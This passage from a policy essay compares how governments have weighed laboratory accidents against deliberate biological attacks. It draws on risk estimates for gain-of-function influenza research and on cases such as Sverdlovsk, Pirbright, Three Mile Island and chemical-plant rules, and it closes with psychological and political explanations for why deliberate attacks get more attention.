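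The World Health Organization estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic caused nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. If the virus came from research, one accident killed more people than all known biological attacks combined. If it came from an animal at a market, the known death toll from accidents remains small, and the comparison with attacks depends on how one interprets the 1977 influenza pandemic and Japan's wartime biological attacks.

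Someone unsure of COVID-19's origin can weight its deaths by the probability that a research accident caused it. A 20 percent probability adds 3 million expected deaths to the toll from accidents. A 1 percent probability adds 150,000, still 30,000 times the toll of the anthrax letters. Past terrorism therefore looks like the deadlier danger only to someone extremely confident that the virus had a natural origin.

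This arithmetic supports the priority claim less than it might seem to. A research origin would suggest that the rules in Wuhan were inadequate, but American inspectors could not have enforced better ones there, although conditions on American grants might have helped. A research origin could also mean that a scientist caught the virus while collecting bats in a cave, which safer laboratories would not have prevented. The people who set budgets between 2001 and 2019 could not have known about COVID-19, but they could have estimated the chance of an accidental pandemic, as several scientists tried to do in 2014.

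### An expected-deaths calculation

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the danger of experiments that make dangerous influenza viruses more transmissible. They multiplied the chance of a pandemic by the number of deaths it would cause. The calculation below, for one laboratory working for one year, uses their infection rate and takes the other figures from within their ranges.

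1. **A worker becomes infected.** American laboratories with select agents reported 4 infections at biosafety level 3 in 2,044 laboratory-years, a chance of about 0.2 percent a year.
2. **The infection spreads around the world.** Estimates run from 5 to 60 percent. At 10 percent, the yearly chance of a pandemic is 0.2 percent × 10 percent = 0.02 percent, or one in 5,000.
3. **The pandemic infects people.** Past influenza pandemics reached 24 to 38 percent of humanity. Taking 30 percent of 7 billion gives 2.1 billion infections.
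4. **Some of them die.** The authors consider fatality rates from 1 percent to 60 percent, the latter close to the rate among known human cases of H5N1 bird flu. At 1 percent, 21 million people die.
5. **Expected deaths.** 0.02 percent × 21 million = 4,200 per laboratory-year.

The figure of 4,200 deaths per laboratory per year is an average over thousands of years in which a laboratory causes no deaths and one year in which 21 million people die.

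The article's own range is 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths. (It gives 2 million deaths for the smallest pandemic, but its inputs yield about 17 million, and only the larger number fits an expected toll of 2,000.) Lipsitch and Inglesby call the calculation illustrative and say it could be too high or too low. Most such work takes place in laboratories with extra precautions, and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at biosafety levels 2 and 4, which understates the infection rate at level 3.

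Fouchier started from the same reports and concluded that the danger in his own laboratory was negligible. He expected a worker there to catch the virus less than once in a million years, and to pass it on less than once in 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. He got there by multiplying several reductions:

| Fouchier's adjustment | Reduces the risk by a factor of about |
|---|---|
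| Counting only viral infections, and per worker, for a staff of ten | 14 |
| Airtight cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccination of staff | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 |
| Less virus shed by vaccinated and treated workers | 100 |
| Quarantine after an exposure | 100 |
| Poorer spread among people than pandemic flu | 2 |

Together these lower the risk by a factor of about 40 million. If the pandemic still kills 21 million people, the expected toll falls from 4,200 deaths per laboratory-year to about 0.0001, or one death per 10,000 laboratory-years.

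Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, challenged nearly every row. A record of no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years could easily occur by chance even if the true rate were as high as 3 in 2,044, so it does not show that the rate is below 1 in 2,044. Many of the workers in the original figures had received vaccines and prompt treatment, so lowering the rate again for these measures counts them twice. Based on clinical data, they thought that vaccination and drugs would make an infected worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times. They found no data to support the factor of 100 for quarantine.

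They also pointed out that the rows are not independent, which is the most serious flaw in the estimate. Drugs and quarantine work only if somebody notices the exposure, and in the CDC accidents of 2014, the people who received the dangerous material did not know they had been exposed. To take an invented figure, suppose one infection in ten goes unnoticed. Even with perfect quarantine for the other nine, the chance that an infection spreads would still be about 1 percent, a tenth of the original 10 percent. Fouchier's adjustments put it at 0.0005 percent. With his infection rate unchanged, this change alone raises the expected toll about 2,000 times, to one death every five years.

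Most of the disagreement is over the chance that an infected worker starts an epidemic. The two sides differ about 20,000-fold on that chance and 2,000-fold on the chance of infection, while varying the fatality rate from 1 to 60 percent changes the result only 60-fold. Better data on how often laboratories miss an exposure would do more to settle the argument than better data on how deadly the viruses are.

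Fouchier's last adjustment weakens his own case for the experiments. He argued that viruses adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well among people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that scientists had justified the experiments as a way to learn which viruses threaten people, and that the less ferrets resemble people, the less anyone learns from them. Later evidence suggests that ferrets are a fairly good guide. *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* (Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues, 2015) compared 240 estimates and found that spread among ferrets explained 66 percent of the variation in spread among people across influenza subtypes. This finding supports both the value of the experiments and the concern that they are dangerous.

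### The Gryphon analysis

During the funding pause that began in 2014, NIH commissioned Gryphon Scientific to study the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research. Gryphon modeled how accidents happen, how far an outbreak might spread and how many people might die. *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies* (2016) contains its slides from a meeting of NSABB, the government's biosecurity advisory board. Gryphon mostly compared modified viruses with natural ones and avoided absolute numbers. An influenza strain that spread as well as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5 percent of patients would be more dangerous than any known natural strain. Every other combination of traits was less dangerous than the 1918 influenza. The risk therefore differs greatly between a few experiments and the rest, which an average for "gain-of-function research" would not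 show.

Gryphon gave one absolute figure, which Klotz quotes. If three infections had gone unnoticed in the 100 influenza laboratories over 20 years, work there might start a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. The three infections were a guess. Gryphon said it knew of no laboratory infections with influenza or coronaviruses, which is puzzling given the laboratory SARS infections of 2003 and 2004, unless Gryphon meant only American laboratories.

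Klotz applied Gryphon's numbers to bird flu research in laboratories as careful as those that handle SARS. He assumed a fatality rate of 5 percent and arrived at 16.4 expected deaths per laboratory-year, adding that no ethics board would approve a study on human subjects with such a toll. For comparison, here are the three calculations with the size of the pandemic held at 21 million deaths:

| Estimate | Chance of infection per laboratory-year | Chance it becomes a pandemic | Expected deaths per laboratory-year |
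|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, with the inputs above | 0.2% | 10% | 4,200 |
| Klotz, from Gryphon's numbers | 0.0045% | 0.4% | 4 |
| Fouchier | 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0001 |

Fouchier was defending the safety of his own work, and Lipsitch had campaigned against such work, so neither was neutral. The middle row is more credible than the bottom one because it does not depend on several safeguards all working at once, but it still rests on a guess about infections that nobody observed.

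All three estimates cover a small class of experiments. An official cannot use them to decide how much to spend on an ordinary tuberculosis laboratory, where an accident may kill a worker but will not start a pandemic.

### The case for putting attacks first

An accident releases whatever agent the lab was working with, usually through one infected worker whose employer may notice. An attacker can choose the agent that spreads or kills best, combine harmful traits that no scientist would have reason to combine, release it in several crowded cities and repeat the attack a month later. Attacks could therefore account for most of the worst outcomes even if they are much rarer than accidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accidental pandemic has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year and kills 20 million people, while a deliberate one has a 1 in 10,000 chance and kills a billion. The expected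 toll is 20,000 deaths a year from accidents and 100,000 from attacks.

Gryphon's work gives this argument some quantitative support. A person secretly infected by an attacker is much more likely to start an outbreak than an infected laboratory worker, who is under medical surveillance and can isolate. In the slides NSABB published, Gryphon calculated that covertly infecting the public with a stolen virus just once every 50 to 200 years would match the risk from accidents. It thought the history of such thefts made that frequency plausible, and concluded that security deserved as much consideration as safety.

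Some of the people most worried about accidents agree that misuse matters. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted the government to estimate the risk of theft too, noting that scientists had used pathogens from their own laboratories to do harm. In *How likely is it that biological agents will be used deliberately*, Inglesby and Relman (2016) complained that the debate over these experiments had paid little attention to deliberate use.

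One reply is that the worst attacks remain hypothetical. Aum Shinrikyo had the motive, money and scientists, but its biological attacks failed. States had far greater means but seldom used biological weapons in the twentieth century, and a contagious weapon would threaten the country that released it. Defenders of the priority can answer that Aum failed for technical reasons and that the techniques keep getting easier. Williams and colleagues note that the genetic material of most RNA viruses may now cost less than $100 to synthesize, although practical laboratory skill may still be an important barrier. This answer supports concern about bioterrorism in the 2020s better than it justifies the budgets set in 2002.

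In a large forecasting tournament that Williams and colleagues describe, biosecurity experts put the chance of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen before 2100 at 3 percent, and forecasters with strong records on geopolitical questions put it at 1 percent. Those figures combine leaks with attacks, so they do not show which danger was greater either.

Accidents can also release germs designed as weapons. A state that breeds an incurable smallpox as a deterrent may never intend to use it, and the most likely release may then be an accident at its own laboratory. Civilian scientists rarely have a reason to build anything so dangerous. Mirror bacteria are the best-known exception, since researchers had peaceful reasons to make them and a leak might be catastrophic. Accidents could therefore cause some of the extreme outcomes, though attackers probably account for more of them.

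Preventing accidents may also hinder attackers. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, accepts that accidents are frequent but usually less severe than misuse, which is rarer. It still calls for more attention to biosafety, partly because training, containment and the reporting of near misses expose work that breaks the rules. If the FBI was right about Ivins, the worst bioterrorist in American history was a laboratory employee, and stricter supervision of his laboratory might have done more to stop him than any stockpile.

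In 2002 it was reasonable to give deliberate attacks priority over laboratory accidents. The sender of the anthrax letters was still unknown, and defectors had described a Soviet program that produced smallpox by the ton. Large vaccine stockpiles made sense even if an attack was unlikely. It is harder to defend how little the government did about accidents after SARS escaped from laboratories in three places within eight months in 2003 and 2004. Those escapes showed that trained staff could lose control of a contagious virus that was no longer circulating. Yet SARS stayed off the select agent list until 2012, and the White House would not even order a count of high-containment laboratories.

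## Other countries and other technologies

The American biological record alone cannot show how states generally behave, because it covers only one country and one field. Further evidence comes from the Soviet Union, Britain and China, and from American nuclear power, nuclear weapons and chemical plants. These cases are famous and well documented rather than randomly sampled, and they exclude any accident that a government successfully hid. Most are known because an accident became public, so they are better evidence of how governments respond to accidents than of how much attention they paid beforehand.

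### The Sverdlovsk leak

In April 1979, anthrax spores drifted from a military compound over the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 68 people. Maintenance workers had failed to replace a vent filter at an anthrax production plant, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001).

Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The story was plausible, since anthrax occurred naturally in the area and foreigners could not go there to check. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to examine the evidence, and he doubted that there had been a leak. As late as 1989 he told the Senate that the evidence favored the Soviet account. He changed his mind after leading a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. The resulting article, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), showed that most victims had lived or worked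 in a narrow strip running downwind from the compound, and that livestock had died farther along the same line.

Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region, admitted the accident in 1992. He said the head of the KGB had ordered the military to scrap the production facilities, but the laboratories had moved elsewhere. A new plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could make an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. In 1998 a Russian general responsible for biological defense still denied that Sverdlovsk had been a military accident.

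This is the clearest case of a state protecting its own dangerous work after a fatal accident. But the Soviet Union had a reason to lie that most governments lack, because it had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and admitting the truth would have exposed a violation. It was also secretive about civilian accidents, and in 1986 it did not announce the Chernobyl disaster until Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. The denial may therefore be better evidence of Soviet secrecy than of how states weigh the risk of accidents against the threat from enemies.

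The United States treated the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak mainly as evidence about the Soviet Union. Through the 1980s, the Reagan administration cited it to show that the Soviets were violating the Biological Weapons Convention. Wampler and Blanton describe long arguments over what the leak revealed about Soviet weapons, but none about laboratory safety elsewhere.

### Britain after Pirbright

In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease appeared on farms in Surrey, near Pirbright, where a publicly funded institute and the vaccine company Merial both worked with the virus. The virus most likely escaped through the site's faulty drains. Foot-and-mouth does not threaten people but is ruinous for farmers. A natural epidemic in 2001 had cost Britain about £8 billion. Early estimates put the cost of the 2007 outbreak at more than £100 million, while Williams and colleagues put it at £47 million.

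The environment ministry, Defra, licensed and inspected the institute but also depended on it to do research and diagnose outbreaks. It had promised £67 million toward rebuilding the site, and its chief veterinary officer sat on the institute's governing body in a personal capacity. Defra's official review, *A Review of the Regulatory Framework for Handling Animal Pathogens* (2007), led by Sir Bill Callaghan, concluded that the ministry had a conflict of interest, because it needed the institute to stay open whatever problems its inspectors found.

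Supervision had been thin. According to the *Sixth Report* of the House of Commons Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee, a single Defra vet, spending less than half their time on the job, covered every laboratory that held the most dangerous animal pathogens. When Merial wrote in 2004 about replacing part of the drains, a Defra official replied that the specification was outside the official's competence. The ministry's only penalty was to withdraw a license. When it doubted the institute's biosecurity, it issued shorter licenses instead, and Callaghan's team knew of nobody who had ever been prosecuted for breaking a license's terms.

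Laboratories working with human pathogens had a stronger regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which supervises workplaces of all kinds. HSE had trained specialist inspectors and spent about £1.5 million on this work in 2006–07. It could also count the high-containment laboratories it oversaw (8 at level 4 and 417 at level 3), which no American agency could do. A British company planning to work with tuberculosis had to notify HSE at least 20 days in advance, even if it used only private money.

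The UK government accepted Callaghan's recommendations. In April 2008 it gave HSE the power to inspect laboratories with animal pathogens and enforce the rules there. It also withheld permission for work with live animal viruses in much of Pirbright until HSE had inspected the buildings. Defra continued to issue licenses until HSE took over in 2015, according to HSE's *Specified Animal Pathogens and SAPO Licensing Requirements*. HSE's *Background on the regulation of specified animal pathogens* explains that differences between the underlying laws and the powers of the Scottish and Welsh governments prevented the promised single legal framework for human and animal pathogens.

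MRCVSonline's *Institute fined £22k for foot-and-mouth failings* reports that the new regulator, HSE, prosecuted the institute for operating a ventilation system incorrectly around infected cattle in 2012 and 2013. No virus was detected outside. The institute pleaded guilty to eight breaches and paid £72,350 in fines and costs. This was a small sum for a national laboratory, but the previous system had apparently never prosecuted anyone.

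Pirbright is strong evidence against the idea that states neglect accidents from their own research. The government took enforcement away from one of its own ministries within nine months, even though no enemy was involved and nobody died. Its concern also lasted. The National Audit Office's *Improving the UK's science capability for managing animal diseases* (2021) notes that HSE regulates the government's own animal disease laboratories at Weybridge as a major hazard. But HSE can only censure government bodies of this kind for breaches of general health and safety law, whereas it could prosecute a private company.

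Fear of attackers also shaped British policy. An anti-terrorism law of 2001 let the police impose security measures on about 400 laboratories. Even the Pirbright accident led one Labour MP, Ian Gibson, to call for a review to keep pathogens from terrorists, according to the NZ Herald. But Britain added its security law to a safety system that already covered ordinary laboratories, whereas the United States had to rely on its security law for much of its enforceable safety regulation.

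### China's Biosecurity Law

China tightened its rules after both attacks and accidents. Zhang (2026), in *China's regulatory regime for medical biotechnology*, traces the country's 2002 export controls on dangerous biological materials partly to the American anthrax letters. In 2004, after laboratory infections with SARS, the government adopted national regulations that classified pathogens by risk and governed the laboratories that handled them. COVID-19 sped up passage of a broad Biosecurity Law, which took effect in April 2021.

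The *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) deals with laboratory accidents at length. China Daily's English text has 11 articles on laboratories that handle pathogens and 5 on bioterrorism and biological weapons. Private individuals may not set up these laboratories. Experiments with highly dangerous pathogens require a high-level laboratory and approval from provincial or national authorities. Laboratories must have emergency plans and report leaks and thefts.

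The penalties are less even. Under the original text, which lawmakers amended in 2024, an institution that runs an unapproved experiment with a highly dangerous pathogen must stop the experiment and destroy or hand over the pathogen. It also receives a warning, and if disease spreads, those responsible lose their posts. The article sets no fine. A foreign organization that collects Chinese genetic samples without permission must pay at least one million yuan, about $154,000, and a Chinese organization at least half that. The difference in fines suggests that lawmakers worried a good deal about foreigners, but it does not show the full punishment, because criminal law may add heavier penalties for a dangerous experiment.

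*China's New Biosecurity Law Gives Limited Insight into Government Priorities* (Haynes, 2021) found the law vague on laboratory procedures and enforcement, and closer to a list of priorities than a working set of rules. This is partly unfair, since the 2004 regulations and the ministries' later rules supply much of the detail. It is harder to find out how well officials enforce them. Zhang writes that China has had no severe laboratory leak since 2020, but outsiders can hardly check this, because the government withheld details of biosafety in Wuhan from the World Health Organization's investigators. China's laws give accidents a prominent place, which counts against the priority claim, but outsiders can see little of how officials apply those laws.

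### Comparing rules across the G20

GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026) attempts a wider comparison, covering ten members of the G20, including the European Union and the African Union. The auditors chose these members partly because they did a lot of biomedical research or had published their rules. They took ten components of good practice, such as training staff and tracking inventory, from the American biosafety manual and looked for similar wording in each member's public laws and guidelines. An analyst rated each component, a second checked the rating, and lawyers reviewed the results.

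| Component | Comparable | Somewhat comparable | Not comparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety program | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Staff training | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Inventory management | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Biosecurity program | 1 | 6 | 3 |

Laboratory guidance in G20 countries is evidence against the claim that misuse took priority over accidents. Eight members had guidance on preventing accidents comparable to the American manual's, but only Canada had comparable guidance on preventing theft and misuse. Japan, South Africa and Britain had none for laboratories in general.

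The gap is smaller than it looks, however. The test for biosecurity was harder than the one for biosafety, because a country had to cover subjects such as cybersecurity, staff vetting and workplace violence prevention to match the American component fully. GAO gave Britain no credit for its police powers over 400 laboratories, presumably because those powers apply only to listed pathogens. GAO also rated extra precautions for the most dangerous pathogens and research separately, and found that Australia, Canada and China had comparable language for at least six of the nine components in that category.

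GAO also did not examine whether countries enforced their rules, and it treated recommendations, such as those in the American manual, the same as requirements. The comparison therefore shows that written guidance on accidents is common, but it does not show that accidents get more effort than attacks.

Scores in the Global Health Security Index can also mislead, because the index relies on public information about countries' systems, and a country can have many biosafety policies that don't cover some of its laboratories. North America received 100 out of 100 for biosafety in 2021, although GAO had been warning for more than a decade that nobody in the United States was responsible for the combined risk of its laboratories. Countries averaged 20.9 for biosafety and 18.7 for biosecurity that year, according to a summary by Williams and colleagues. Both averages are poor and almost the same.

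### Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

On March 28, 1979, five days before the Sverdlovsk leak, a reactor owned by private utilities partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. No death has been clearly linked to the accident, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates that the two million people nearby received an average radiation dose smaller than that of a chest X-ray.

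The NRC nevertheless responded severely. It held up operating licenses for new reactors for months, ordered plants to improve control rooms and retrain operators, required evacuation planning for the surrounding ten miles, and stationed inspectors permanently at the plants. Utilities had already been cancelling reactors because of rising costs and weaker demand for electricity, so the accident does not explain all of the industry's decline. But fear of an enemy cannot explain the new rules, since no one caused the accident deliberately.

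Three Mile Island also differed from the laboratory lapses of 2014 in having a regulator ready to act. Congress had abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, largely because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Callaghan later found the same kind of conflict at Defra.

The NRC had no authority over most of the plants that made material for nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy owned these plants and largely supervised itself. In 1988 the public learned of serious incidents at the department's Savannah River reactors in South Carolina, some of which officials had kept quiet for decades. That year Congress created an outside safety board for the weapons plants, but the board could only investigate and make recommendations. The United States had regulated private reactors much more strictly than its own weapons plants, although both posed the same danger of a radioactive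 release.

The Pentagon has also acknowledged 32 serious accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps needed to explode, and a government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The Air Force still kept armed bombers in the air after the accident so that a Soviet surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground.

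In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used such incidents to test two theories. According to the first, a well-run organization can operate dangerous technology almost without accidents if it trains people carefully, installs backups and learns from mistakes. According to the second, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after Three Mile Island, complicated and tightly connected systems will sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw, and backups can add new ways to fail. Sagan chose nuclear weapons as a hard test for Perrow's theory because their safety record looked excellent. He found many more close calls than he had expected.

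In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a precaution against sabotage brought the US Air Force close to a serious accident. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which was connected to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong alarm rang, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

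Sagan also argued that the military learned slowly because commands kept their mistakes secret and had reasons to avoid blame. But officials did respond to accidents. Engineers made it much less likely that a crash or fire would set off a weapon, and no weapon has exploded with a nuclear yield by accident. When another B-52 with four hydrogen bombs crashed in Greenland in 1968, the Air Force ended its routine armed flights within days. This was a real restriction on security work, although long-range missiles had already made the flights less necessary.

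### Two sets of rules for chemical plants

An American chemical plant can release a poisonous cloud because a pipe breaks or because someone blows the pipe up. Separate federal programs cover accidents and attacks, so chemical plants allow an unusually direct comparison between the two.

The accident rules came first. In December 1984 a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and a smaller leak in West Virginia followed in 1985. Congress strengthened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and in 1996 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued detailed requirements. Under them, about 12,000 facilities must analyze their hazards, estimate their worst possible release, and prepare for emergencies. The Labor Department has related rules to protect workers.

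The security program began in 2007, more than five years after September 11. The Department of Homeland Security required plants with large stocks of certain chemicals to report them, and it ordered those at highest risk to adopt security plans. The program covered about 3,200 facilities when its legal authority expired on July 28, 2023. After that, the department could no longer inspect plants under the program or enforce their security plans.

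Congress made the accident rules permanent but put an expiry date on the anti-terrorism program, which suggests that fear of adversaries does not reliably outweigh fear of accidents. The program's lapse is weaker evidence, because the House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it and a single senator, Rand Paul, blocked quick passage in the Senate. Paul has also campaigned for stricter control of risky biological research, so even one politician's priorities may not divide neatly into attacks and accidents.

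The accident rules have also been unstable. The EPA strengthened them in January 2017, removed much of what it had added in 2019, and strengthened them again in 2024. In March 2025 it announced that it would reconsider the 2024 version. These reversals affect additional duties, such as studying safer technologies and bringing in outside auditors, while the core requirements from 1996 rest on a statute that does not expire.

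Security concerns weakened the accident rules in one way. In 1999, Congress restricted public access to plants' worst-case estimates because it feared that terrorists would use them to choose targets. As with the secrecy of the Select Agent Program, people who might have learned from the information lost access to it.

### Sorting the cases

The cases can be compared by whether officials feared an accident or a deliberate act, and by whether the activity was private business or the state's own security work.

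| Case | Feared harm | Who ran the activity | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk | Accident | State, for security | Denial; production moved elsewhere |
| American weapons plants | Accident | State, for security | Self-supervision, then an advisory board |
| Nuclear-armed bombers | Accident | State, for security | Secrecy, better devices, eventual end to flights |
| Pirbright | Accident | State institute and private company | Independent regulator |
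| Three Mile Island | Accident | Private | Extensive new rules |
| Chemical safety | Accident | Private | Permanent legal requirements |
| Chemical security | Deliberate | Private | Temporary program, now lapsed |
| Locks on nuclear weapons | Deliberate, by an insider or thief | State, for security | Early use in Europe, long delay on submarines |

China's law does not fit in one row because it covers both kinds of harm in both kinds of laboratory.

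The last row needs explanation. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could use a stolen weapon or fire one without permission. The Navy feared that such locks might prevent a submarine from firing when ordered, so it left them off its missiles for decades. The military accepted this risk of deliberate misuse for the same reason it accepted crashes, which was to keep its weapons ready for use against an enemy.

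In these cases, who ran the activity predicts the response better than whether the harm was deliberate. Private nuclear and chemical plants faced binding accident rules, while weapons programs operated in secret or were supervised by the people who ran them. The two nuclear examples are the best comparison because the country and type of hazard are roughly the same. In the chemical programs, the owner is the same instead, and the accident rules were more durable than the security rules.

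This suggests a different pattern, in which governments are lenient toward dangerous work that serves their own purposes. That explains why Defra was reluctant to close an institute it relied on, even though foot-and-mouth research had little to do with foreign enemies, and why the Soviet Union kept producing anthrax after its anthrax killed Soviet citizens. Such a government would neglect some accidents because of who might cause them, rather than because they were accidents.

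Leniency toward the state's own work does not fully explain American laboratory oversight, because private laboratories did not face the strictest rules. A company working with unmodified tuberculosis faced almost no specific supervision, while a university with federal grants had to follow NIH's rules on genetic engineering. The most likely reason is that NIH could attach conditions to its own money without asking Congress for a new law. The funding ban of July 2026 is another exception, since it restricted research that the government had paid for and many of its scientists valued.

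Explaining a rule's strictness by how much the government valued the activity is circular if that value is inferred from the rule itself. The value has to be measured before the accident, for instance by the money committed. Defra had promised Pirbright £67 million, so it clearly valued the institute, but the government still put the institute under an independent regulator. Leniency can end when the harm reaches people outside the laboratory who are able to complain, as Surrey's farmers were, unlike the residents of Sverdlovsk.

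Eight examples are too few to separate all these influences. Secrecy, the political power of the victims, the existence of an independent regulator and the size of the accident also differ from case to case, and these four factors alone produce 16 combinations even if each is treated as yes-or-no. Half of the examples come from the American nuclear and chemical industries, which borrowed ideas from one another and answered to the same Congress, so they are not fully independent. Three Mile Island and Pirbright are enough to refute the claim that states always neglect accidents, but showing that states usually favor one danger over the other would require a much larger sample, including dangerous activities that never had a famous accident.

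## Why adversaries might get more attention than accidents

The accidents at Three Mile Island and Pirbright led to strict rules, so any tendency to favor threats from adversaries must depend on circumstances. There are four main explanations for such a tendency. People may see intended harm as worse than accidental harm. Officials may get emergency money and powers by naming an enemy. Agencies may protect the research they fund and the programs they run. Finally, safety rules burden people who can complain, while an attack gives officials someone else to blame. There may also have been no bias, and officials may have judged attacks to be the greater risk.

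### Judging intended harm

People consider intentional harm worse than accidental harm, one of the oldest and most reliable findings in moral psychology, according to a review by Cushman (2015). This judgment can be reasonable, since someone who meant to cause harm may try again. In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013), the Princeton psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske asked whether intent also changes people's estimates of how much damage occurred.

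Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment* describes an experiment in which 80 people read about the head of a profit-sharing company whose poor investment cost his employees part of their pay. Some read that he had invested badly on purpose, so that employees would work harder for future profits, and others that he had made a mistake. The employees lost the same amount in both versions, but participants rated the harm 39 percent greater when it was intended.

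In other experiments, participants saw a rapid series of losses from a town's water shortage, such as $600 worth of crops, and estimated the total. In one of these experiments, described in the blog post *Making the Bad Seem Worse* (2013), the losses came to $2,862. People who thought a drought was responsible estimated $2,753 on average, while people who thought a man had deliberately diverted the river estimated $5,120, which is 79 percent too high. The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* reports that the error persisted when participants could earn money for accuracy. It also persisted when they could propose punitive damages separately, so they were not simply using the total to punish the man.

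Ames and Fiske attributed the effect to a wish to blame. In the experiments where they measured that wish, it statistically accounted for the whole difference between intended and unintended harm. The company experiment is the better parallel to a laboratory accident, because a person caused the loss in both versions. The water experiment cannot separate the effect of intent from the effect of having someone to blame, because nobody causes a drought.

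There is little reason to trust the exact percentages. Ames and Fiske (2015) found in a follow-up, *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, that people who had read about an intended harm chose to blame and punish even when they could do other appealing tasks instead. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, reran one experiment from that follow-up with 723 people instead of 201 and found a significantly smaller effect. They did not rerun the 2013 experiments. In all, they repeated 26 online experiments by various researchers, and 14 replicated.

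Other research supports the general direction of this effect. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, judges, attorneys and lay people rated how harmful various actions were on a nine-point scale. The accidental and intended harms covered the same range of severity, yet all three groups rated the intended ones as more harmful. The judges and attorneys also rated accidental harm lower than lay people did, which widened the gap. Professional experience evidently does not remove the effect, although lawyers may be a special case because their work requires them to distinguish intent from accident.

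Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, applied similar ideas to policy in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change* (2007). He noted that the Iraq war had already cost the United States more than the expected cost of joining the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997. He attributed Americans' stronger reaction to terrorism only partly to intent. September 11 had given them a vivid, easily recalled example, and they expected action against terrorists to protect them soon, whereas cutting emissions would mostly help people later or elsewhere. Sunstein predicted that Americans would accept major climate measures only if a striking event showed that they had much to gain soon, or if the costs proved low. The first condition is close to the warning-shot explanation. Unlike climate change, a laboratory leak could within weeks harm the people who pay for prevention.

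Laboratory studies of individuals cannot show how a government sets its priorities. Participants judged harm that had already happened, after just seeing its size, while officials have to guess how likely future harm is. Participants also did not have to divide a fixed budget between preventing attacks and preventing accidents. Ames and Fiske suggested that policymakers sometimes spend too much on preventing murder and terrorism, but their experiments did not test this. Yonas (2025) points out in *Prioritizing Intent in Judgments of Intergroup and Intragroup Harms* that moral psychologists often study harm between individuals and rarely consider groups. In a legislature, committees, lobbyists and budget analysts might correct an individual bias or make it worse.

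The effect is also too small to explain most of the 80-to-1 ratio between spending on attack-only programs and spending on select agent oversight. If officials overestimated the harm from attacks by 79 percent and spent in proportion, they would spend less than twice as much as they should. A bias of that size would be hard to detect among the ratio's other causes.

In the United States, a deliberate release has not always provoked a stronger response than an accident that did equal or less harm. The Rajneesh cult bought the salmonella for its 1984 attack from a medical supply company, but Congress did not regulate transfers of dangerous pathogens until 1996. The laboratory lapses of 2014 made nobody ill, yet the government paused funding for some research within months. The two episodes are 30 years apart and differ in many ways, but they show that intent is neither necessary nor sufficient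 for a strong response.

### Naming an existential threat

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde proposed a different mechanism in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They treated "security" as a way of presenting an issue. A political leader declares that something the community values, such as the state itself, will not survive without extraordinary measures. If the audience accepts this claim, the leader can spend money and use powers that ordinary politics would not allow. Otherwise, the issue still competes with everything else in ordinary politics. The three scholars called a successful attempt "securitization".

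In an early example, President Truman ordered cuts in nondefense spending at the start of the Korean War. The agency that became CDC expanded its ordinary outbreak investigations, renamed them the Epidemic Intelligence Service and justified them as a "first line of defense" against biological sabotage, so the government counted them as defense spending. According to Kosal, in *How COVID-19 is reshaping U.S. national security policy*, less than 0.7 percent of the service's cases in its first 50 years involved terrorism or intentional injury. Most of the rest were natural outbreaks, chronic disease, workplace and environmental problems, or accidents. The service was funded out of fear of an enemy but mostly did other work, much as the select agent rules later required safety plans under a law against bioterrorism.

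In principle, an accident could receive the same treatment. The theory covers environmental dangers, which have no enemy, and the Pentagon's budget request for 2022 called COVID-19 the "greatest proximate threat to our nation's security", ahead of China. In November 2021, the Secretary of Defense told his department to prepare for accidental biological incidents as well as natural and deliberate ones. Kosal considers it a mistake to blend disease and weapons in this way, because building or using a biological weapon is a political decision and a natural outbreak is not.

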